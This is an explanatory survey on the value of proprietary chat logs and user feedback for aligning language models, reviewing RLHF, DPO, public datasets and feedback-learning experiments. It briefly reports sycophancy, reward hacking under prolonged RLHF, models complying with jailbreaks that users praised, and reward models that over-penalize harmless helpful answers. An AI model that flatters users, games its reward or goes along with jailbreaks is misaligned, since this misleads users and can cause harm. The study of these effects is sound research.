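# How much proprietary user interaction data matters for aligning language models

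## User interaction data and how it enters alignment training

User interaction data is the record of what people type to a deployed language model, what the model answers, and how people react. A company that runs a popular chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude collects large numbers of conversations, thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and behaviour such as a user rewording a question after a poor answer. Most of this data is proprietary, meaning that only the company running the product can use it. Developers can use it in alignment training, the stage of training intended to make a model behave as people want. They can also pay annotators for data, take it from public collections, or generate it with other models. It is still unclear how much the private data adds to these alternatives.

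Outsiders have to infer how much proprietary user interaction data matters for alignment because they cannot see the largest collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the main public chat logs, observed that wealthy vendors hold vast numbers of user queries and often decline to release them for competitive reasons. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which relies on another public log, made a similar criticism that companies disclose little about what their users do.

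"Aligned" also has two senses here. It can mean that a model gives the answers its users prefer, or that its answers are honest and safe even when users would rather hear something else. A gain in user ratings is good evidence of the first but only loosely related to the second, which needs separate evidence. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests that came just before users praised a model were slightly more toxic than requests drawn at random. When they read the examples, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with a request it should have refused. A more ordinary version of the problem is sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy in April 2025.

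### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that point it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a prompt that begins "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gives the name and then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Everything that produces the second kind of behaviour is called post-training.

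Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples may come from paid writers, a stronger model or selected conversations. SFT makes each word of an example more likely, given the words before it. This teaches the model what an answer looks like but doesn't show it worse answers to avoid.

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made by showing someone two answers to one prompt and asking which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the answer, on a scale of five or eight points. In early work, however, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reduced even eight-point ratings to better or worse before training on them.

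A few hundred thousand such pairs cannot cover everything a model might say, so developers train a reward model to generalize from them. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The standard way to connect those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

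Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. A choice the model gave a low probability therefore changes the scores more than one it gave a high probability.

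The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. The reward model learns which answer was preferred, but both may have been wrong. The formula also gives each answer one score for all users. If two groups of users want different things, a plain Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreement as noise around one shared preference, and collecting more ratings doesn't change that.

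The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. If this runs long enough, it ends in reward hacking, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They maximize the average of r − β·log(π/π_ref), where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

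Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023, removes the separate reward model. The mathematics of the previous step implies that if a model has fully optimized some reward, that reward can be recovered from the model as r = β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers share a prompt. The developer can then compute the loss from the preference pairs and the two models' probabilities. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, but it needs the same kind of data, so it doesn't settle where the preferences should come from.

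A newer branch of post-training uses no preference data. In mathematics and some programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, and developers use the result as the reward. User ratings are least useful in these areas and most useful where quality is a matter of judgement.

### Four things that users supply

User data can enter the process just described at four places, and a developer without users has a different substitute for each.

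User interaction data most obviously contributes prompts. The prompt distribution, meaning the mix of requests a model trains on, determines which situations the training covers, and a company with a chatbot knows what its customers ask. Other developers can take prompts from a public log, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, or pay people to write them. Most of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with weak models from 2023, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the prompts are valuable on their own, because a developer can have a better model write new answers.

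Then there is feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Implicit feedback is a reaction from which a developer infers approval or disapproval: the user corrects the model, asks again in other words, or says thank you. The usual substitute is paid annotators, and it is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000 as a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and much of the early material fit only to throw away. For Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) passes on an outside estimate of about 8 million dollars for preference data alone. Yet professional workforces still produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert, which is at least a hint that ratings from users do not replace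 them. (The two sources also mix, as when contractors read ChatGPT conversations.)

A model can also do the judging. The same release included about 3,000 expert judgements, mostly by graduate students working in their own subjects. GPT-4's judgements matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This is a strong result for a 2023 model, but agreement with annotators is again alignment in the first sense, and the model can have the same biases as the annotators. Developers have not disclosed how they now divide labelling between people and models.

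A live training loop is harder to copy. Each round of training changes how a model writes and what mistakes it makes, so old ratings come to describe answers the model no longer gives. This explains the interest in on-policy data, which is data about answers from the model being trained, though in practice developers use the term loosely for answers from the current family of models. Lambert reports research showing that such data is particularly important for effective RLHF, compared with popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A company with users can give some of them a new version, record their interactions, train on the data and repeat the process.

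Much of this loop does not require users, however. A developer can take stored prompts, have the current model answer them, and send the answers to annotators or a model judge the same day. The labels are then fully on-policy, but the developer still lacks the reply a real user would have given. Simulated users are an attempt to supply that reply, with a second model playing the user and continuing the conversation. Even these simulations tend to start from real logs. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used 224,501 public conversations for training, each with a generated statement of what the user wanted.

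Last, logs reveal mistakes on requests that no test designer thought of, and give some idea of how common those mistakes are. Public logs can provide part of this information. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted 7,304 conversations with GPT-4; an automatic filter flagged something the user wrote in 368 of these, and something GPT-4 wrote in 109. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, another public log, to study failures in ordinary use. But the models in that sample are mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and the conversations end in May 2024, so a developer who reads them learns about failures in another company's older models. To find failures in its own model without user logs, the developer has to rely on testers, or on simulated users with a model judging the transcripts, and neither method can measure how often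 a failure happens to real customers.

### The public stand-ins

Most research in this field relies on three public sources. One is WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that put two chatbots running OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Users got free access in exchange for their data, and had to consent twice before chatting. The first large release holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Despite its name, it has about 3.2 million public conversations, because toxic ones were removed. The users probably know more about technology than most people, since they found the chatbots on Hugging Face. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million users in the larger collection and found that nearly 95% had a single conversation. Only 837 had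 at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which is the kind of history commercial chatbot providers have for their regular users.

WildChat-4.8M also contains less usable data than its size suggests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed exact duplicates, conversations that overlapped with the earlier release, and those not in English, which left 1,016,665. A filter for repeated wording then reduced these to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studied WildChat alongside private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and treats its findings about individual users with caution.

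LMSYS-Chat-1M is older and narrower than WildChat. LMSYS, a research group that began among several universities, collected a million conversations between April and August 2023 from a free website that offered 25 models and required no registration. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, and nearly half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot that the group had built. Zheng and colleagues describe most of the users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and say that some clusters of near-identical messages may have come from scripts. The dataset has no preference labels. Liu and colleagues find that its conversations are shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and consider WildChat closer to real needs.

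Public preference labels come from Chatbot Arena, a site from the same group. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad"; the site then reveals the names. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each model rather than each answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), the site's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors.

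Arena (the site's current name) is now only partly a public source. It is a company that publishes a fraction of the data it collects. The release by LMArena (2025) contained 140,000 conversations with votes, from April to July of that year. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers who test unreleased models on the site receive conversation data to help improve them. A laboratory without a chatbot can therefore get new reactions to its model from people who chose their own prompts. However, these people came to the site to compare models, while most people use chatbots for other reasons.

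### What a direct test would look like

The owner of a private store of user interaction data could measure its value most cleanly by training the same base model twice, with the same computing power and data budget. One version would use the private data, and the other would use whatever public logs, human annotation and machine-generated labels the budget could buy. Blind comparisons by ordinary users would show which version people prefer, but honesty and safety would need separate tests, since a gain in preference could conceal a loss in either. Further versions, trained with only the prompts or only the ratings, would show which part of the data accounted for any improvement.

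The published evidence only approximates a comparison between models trained on proprietary user data and models trained on bought data. Academic experiments can control what goes into training, but they use public logs and mostly small models. Companies can run live tests on real users, but these usually compare a new version of the product with the old one, not with a version trained on bought data. Comparisons between companies reflect differences in their private data, but also every other difference in staff, computing power and base models.

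## Experiments that learn from the feedback in public chat logs

Several groups have trained models on the implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and their results seem to conflict. Some models improved when they learned from users' complaints, and others got worse. The results are hard to interpret partly because these experiments usually also use a stronger model or a reward model, which can raise scores without any help from users. The most informative experiments include a control that removes only the users' feedback.

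### How much feedback the logs contain

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of these conversations. Users repeated or reworded the request in 37 cases, pointed out a mistake in 31, asked for something the answer should have included in 24, and gave praise in nine.

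*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat's first million conversations. Opening requests made up 27.07% of the messages and later new requests 40.40%. Users retried the same task with feedback in 26.51% and without it in 4.77%, and the remaining 1.25% were praise. Excluding opening requests, about 36% of messages were retries with feedback and under 2% were praise. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found less feedback in a sample of 10,000 follow-ups from the same log: 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

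The gap between 36% and 17% comes mostly from different definitions of feedback. Jin and colleagues count a message as feedback if it refines or extends the earlier request. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. Peng and colleagues told their classifier, the open model gpt-oss-120b, to treat a follow-up as neutral unless it gave strong evidence of approval or disapproval. Praise is very rare in both counts, which Jin and colleagues attribute to satisfied users ending the conversation.

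Silence is hard to interpret, since a user who stops writing may have what they wanted or may have given up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems with training a reward model on users' reactions. The data has no definite negative examples, because a missing reaction doesn't prove dislike. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction. Broken code, for instance, probably brings a user back sooner than a wrong date in a history answer, so a reward model trained only on reactions would learn more about code than about dates.

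A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a follow-up that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, asks for an analogy with a kitchen and requests an unrelated poem. Every good answer to the original question should get the fact right, but a model should not learn to add kitchen analogies for everyone. When Li and colleagues had a model split real follow-ups into such parts, about 19% of the parts were corrections that any good answer would need, 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave no reliable direction. In the same paper, a model rated the first feedback on a task as relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of cases with simulated users but only 50.4% with real ones. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore do much worse on real logs.

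Finding the feedback automatically adds further errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the open model Mixtral on conversations they had read themselves, and only 58 of the 134 passages it marked as feedback matched the human annotation. They then used the same method to collect 173,859 examples from all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a large share of that dataset is probably mislabelled. Liu and colleagues annotated every turn in about a hundred conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the turns with feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged had none. Newer models seem to do better. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand, most of the positive and negative ones were right.

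Even correctly identified feedback can be misleading. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that Liu and colleagues read, many of the requests whose answers drew praise were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules), and users praised the model to encourage it further. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers in both logs and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

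### Imitating the answers users praised

The simplest way to use this feedback is to fine-tune a model on the answers that users liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a raw text predictor with 7 billion parameters, using 8,448 praised answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's answers beat the raw model's 78% of the time. But almost any collection of chat answers will teach a raw model to behave like an assistant, and training on the same number of randomly chosen chats still produced a 75% win rate. With two open reward models as judges, praised answers had an advantage of 4 and 6 points over random chats. Further training that also used complaints raised the win rate under GPT-4 to 79%.

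Imitating old chat logs can make a good assistant much worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on answers in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for conversations with feedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older OpenAI models had written the WildFeedback answers, and an earlier analysis found that users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The users' messages may still be useful even though the answers are out of date.

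### Rewriting an answer to meet the complaint

Complaints are more common than praise, and many of them state what was wrong. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned these complaints into preference pairs. They took conversations in which a user had tried again with feedback and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to revise its earlier answer using that feedback. They then trained the same model on these pairs with DPO, treating the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The prompt also included a "persona", a summary in up to five points of how that user liked questions answered, which a model had written from the user's history.

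All the assistant's answers in WildChat were replaced with new versions written by Llama, to avoid training Llama on OpenAI's outputs. The users' complaints are about the original answers, so they may not fit the new ones.

The test used later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model played the role of each user and chose between Llama's answer and ChatGPT's original one. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. In the control, Llama wrote its second answer without seeing the complaint or its first attempt, and training on those pairs gave a win rate of 46.3%. The users' feedback therefore accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. The control also used WildChat's prompts, so the 5.7 points exclude any benefit from the prompts themselves.

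On AlpacaEval, which involves no particular user, the margin nearly disappeared. The version with feedback scored 35.2 and the control 34.7 after an adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers. Without the adjustment, the scores were 38.5 and 31.0, so much of the apparent advantage probably came from length. Jin and colleagues also asked ten raters to compare answers, and the raters preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. The raters did not compare it with the control, so their votes do not measure what the feedback added.

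The training also depended heavily on a filter. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and Jin and colleagues threw out revisions that scored lower than the original, along with pairs that suggested a poor prompt. On the test with real users' conversations, the method gained 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 points without it. Peng and colleagues list Athene among the conventional reward models, which usually learn from large sets of preference pairs. User feedback therefore supplemented conventional preference data in this experiment rather than replacing it.

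Their other method relied on Athene even more. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, Athene scored them based on the user's persona, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The model trained on these pairs won 51.3% of the comparisons on users' conversations, while the same training without personas gave 47.9%. The difference grew to 8.3 points when the comparison covered only how well an answer suited the user. On AlpacaEval the scores were 77.9 with personas and 77.0 without, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, they were 64.3 and 64.4. Using a user's history evidently helps a model suit that user, but it hardly affects the model's answers to other people. Private data should have a clear advantage for building personas, because most people in WildChat have very little history. Jin and colleagues accepted users with as few as three conversations.

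They also report better reasoning, with average accuracy on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the feedback in that experiment came from scripts, not users. The scripts took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a public dataset in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The gain may be real, but it demonstrates the value of expert annotation written as user feedback.

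Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got nearly the opposite result. They selected conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request twice, once from scratch and once given the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two new answers. On WildChat, the answer that used the complaint won only 44% of the time even when the reward model was given the complaint, and 9% when it was given just the original request. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the figures were 48% and 19%.

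The researchers also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these conversations at a time. Training on answers that used the user's complaint led to higher scores than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people. It led to lower scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which consists of long requests from real users. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 before fine-tuning to 23.4 after training on answers that used complaints from WildChat.

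| Experiment | Test | With user feedback | Control without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, praised answers or random chats | Wins over raw Mistral-7B, GPT-4 as judge | 78% | 75% |
| Jin and colleagues, revised or fresh answers | WildChat users' later conversations | 52.0% | 46.3% |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| Jin and colleagues, rewards with or without personas | WildChat users' later conversations | 51.3% | 47.9% |
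| | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B on WildChat | MT-Bench | 6.86 | 6.38 |
| | WildBench | 23.4 | 28.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B on WildChat | MT-Bench | 6.32 | 5.77 |
| | WildBench | 31.8 | 51.7 |

One reason for the difference is the model that wrote the new answers. Llama was revising its own work, so a complaint could identify a fault it had missed. GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than most of the models in the logs, and a fresh attempt already fixed many of the faults that users had complained about, so the complaint added less and could still mislead. Jin and colleagues also filtered out bad revisions and used DPO, which learns from the contrast between two answers, while Liu and colleagues had no such filter and trained by imitation. Jin and colleagues tried imitation too, and it did worse than DPO.

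The tests differ too. A revised answer contains things the user asked for only later, so a model trained to imitate it learns to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing may help with short, vague questions like those in MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so guessing draws the model away from its instructions. On this reading, the two studies agree more than they first appear to. Feedback helped most when the judge took account of a particular user or when the request left a lot open, and it had little effect or did harm on detailed requests from strangers.

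Complaints were not a reliable guide to useful training prompts either. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to two sets of requests from the same logs: requests that had drawn complaints and requests chosen at random. Both models did at least as well on WildBench when trained on the random set, and this held for both logs.

### Learning from the complaint without a rewrite

Kleine Buening and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich, found a way to use the follow-up without a rewritten answer, a stronger model or a reward model. They take an answer from the log and have the model compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that answer. The second time, it also sees the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The difference between the two is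 the training signal, which they call the token-level advantage:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers with a full sentence beginning with "YES," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 before reading the complaint and 0.05 after. The comma's advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its advantage is about +0.29. After training,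 the model is more likely to stop after "YES" even when there is no complaint to read. The method is a form of self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

An irrelevant follow-up should have little effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example where the user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the advantages stay close to zero throughout the email. This gives the method some protection against the new requests that make up much of a real log.

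They also argue that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's own unstated reward. One assumption is that the model updates on the follow-up by Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y), where p is the probability that the user writes o after answer y. If this held literally, a complaint would make the model favor the kind of answer the user complained about, because a user is most likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that breaks the rule. In practice the model uses the message as an instruction, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does. A method that did maximize the user's reward would do so for every user, including one who wants flattery or help with something dangerous. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone cannot distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

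Four models were trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations containing about 50,000 follow-ups. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
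| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to a developer with a modern training process, because this version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had already been through preference training. Training on user follow-ups added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The two Olmo checkpoints differ by 16.1 points on the same benchmark before any training on follow-ups. The results suggest that follow-ups add a little information that the earlier preference data lacked. However, AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and the table gives no error bars, so a change of about a point could be due to chance.

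Selecting the conversations helped somewhat. When Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced WildFeedback with 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. They did not pair answers with follow-ups from other conversations, which would have shown more directly how much of the gain depended on what users wrote.

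Li and colleagues later ran the same method on simulated feedback and saw almost no benefit. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, while Ministral 14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method separates necessary corrections from optional refinements. It trains the main model on the corrections and uses a second component to determine when a refinement applies. With this method, Qwen scored 55.9 and Ministral 53.2. On real WildChat feedback, Ministral gained about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on IFEval, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Better handling of the feedback therefore improves results, though the gains from real users remain modest.

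### Reward models built from user reactions

Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University built a reward model called WildReward from English and Chinese conversations in WildChat-4.8M. They used gpt-oss-120b to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They moved about 12,310 neutral examples into the positive group because the user had praised an answer on a similar subject within two turns. They discarded the remaining neutral examples, which left about 186,000 examples in total.

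Each reaction applies to a single answer, so there are no preference pairs for a Bradley-Terry model. Peng and colleagues numbered the four remaining levels 1 to 4 and trained the model to estimate the probability that an answer ranks above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is one plus the sum of those probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score is a position on a fixed scale from 1 to 4, so scores for answers to different prompts can be compared.

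WildReward was tested against eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version came first on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best. It also led narrowly on a test of picking correct answers. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. It ranked in the middle on a test of predicting human preferences, with 62.5% against a best score of 64.6%. It is a little surprising that a model trained on users' reactions did better, compared with the other models, at recognizing correct answers than at predicting what people prefer.

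The labelling procedure may be part of the explanation. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the answer good or bad based on its own judgment of the answer's quality. Some of the 186,000 labels may therefore record a capable model's opinion instead of the user's. Peng and colleagues do not report how many, and they did not train a version on labels made without the users' messages. This makes it hard to say how far WildReward is evidence for the value of user data rather than machine labelling.

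The effect of user diversity is easier to isolate. Peng and colleagues built pairs of datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other, and the dataset with more users consistently produced a better reward model. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared data from 1,268 users with an equal amount from ten very active ones. A popular chatbot has far more users than either study could draw on, but neither study shows whether the benefit continues to grow at that scale.

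WildReward also shows that a few misleading user reactions can distort a reward model. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then trained a smaller WildReward with and without the corrections. The corrections raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on tests where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on tests where the request was harmless and the model should have helped. The reward model went from almost always favouring compliance to penalizing too many helpful answers. Accuracy on ordinary chat was 80.0% without the corrections and 79.3% with them, so a check of ordinary chat alone would have missed both problems.

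Finally, Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from a public instruction dataset. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 33.1 to 41.3 when it wrote new answers throughout training and WildReward scored them. In the same set-up, the score rose to 37.9 with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. ArmoRM was not the strongest of the eight alternatives, so this comparison doesn't show that WildReward beats the best available reward model. When the training pairs were instead prepared in advance from the original Llama's answers, WildReward had almost no effect. A developer can evidently get much of the benefit of on-policy training from old user reactions, provided the model writes new answers during training.

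### What the public logs leave untested

The public logs in these experiments differ from a company's private data in ways that could make them look either more or less useful. The complaints in WildChat are about older OpenAI models, which could make the logs look less useful than fresh data from the model in training. Kleine Buening and colleagues also could only approximate their method, because the exact version requires the probabilities that OpenAI's models gave to their own answers, which the logs do not include.

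Jin and colleagues expect major gains from letting a deployed model keep learning from its own users, but these studies have tested this only with simulated users. In one study, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the replies of a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge with the same taste preferred the new answers more than 85% of the time. The simulated user objected promptly and clearly to anything it disliked, which real users often don't do.

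The models are also small, between 1.4 and 14 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how the results would carry over to larger ones. A larger model may understand a vague complaint better, but it also makes fewer mistakes for users to correct and can produce a better answer on a fresh attempt. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval from self-distillation than Qwen3-8B did, but its score on hard prompts fell.

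Nearly all the scores come from model judges, which makes the studies hard to compare. Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 20.9 on AlpacaEval when Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 33.1 when Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. That gap is larger than most of the gains from user feedback. Only comparisons within a study are reliable, and even these mainly measure whether people would like the answers. Apart from the tests of refusals, the experiments provide little evidence about honesty or safety.

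Public logs also contain only text. A company can record deliberate signals, such as the heart reactions that Meta has used, and behaviour that never appears in a transcript. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements, and eye movements by webcam, while 59 paid workers read answers to 1,336 multi-turn questions. A reward model that used these signals predicted the workers' preferences 64% of the time, against 55% for one that used only the text. Using it in DPO training of eight language models nearly tripled the improvement in answer quality. The sample was small and unusual, and few chatbot users would agree to a webcam. But a company can record mouse movements on its own website, and researchers can't recover this feedback from WildChat.

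## Experiments that train on the prompts users send

Most experiments on user feedback use the same prompts in the control, so they can't measure how much the prompts themselves help. The prompts may be more valuable than the feedback, because every conversation contains a request but only a minority of users' follow-ups contain usable feedback, and a developer can pay someone else to judge the answers.

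### InstructGPT and the public task collections

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3. Most of the training prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. About 40 contractors, not the customers, wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, usually without knowing the context of the request.

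For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections that restate standard language-processing tasks as instructions. On customers' prompts, OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

These figures overstate the value of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF and the other two models had not. OpenAI's SFT model is a fairer comparison, because it had only been trained to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which the contractors had written. The FLAN model beat it in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model in 26.8%, while InstructGPT beat it in 73.4%. So even without reinforcement learning, training on a small set of examples close to what customers wanted worked much better than training on a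 million academic ones.

However, the answers differed as well as the prompts. Contractors wrote their answers to help a customer, while the public collections contain answers to tasks designed for automatic scoring. The test prompts also came from the Playground, though from customers whose data was not in the training set. The researchers probably helped the FLAN and T0 models by picking the version of each that scored highest with OpenAI's reward model.

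Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result partly to a mismatch in tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. In 2022 few developers outside OpenAI could have known those proportions. But OpenAI had also lacked such data at first, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. It paid contractors to invent prompts, some based on the uses people had described when they applied for access.

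### Real prompts against generated ones

Developers without users can now have a model write the prompts, which is cheaper. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) made the best-controlled comparison of such prompts with real users' prompts, in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took the opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had open models write new answers to the remaining 453,889 prompts. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the prompts and the answers. When a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it makes up a plausible request, which it can then answer.

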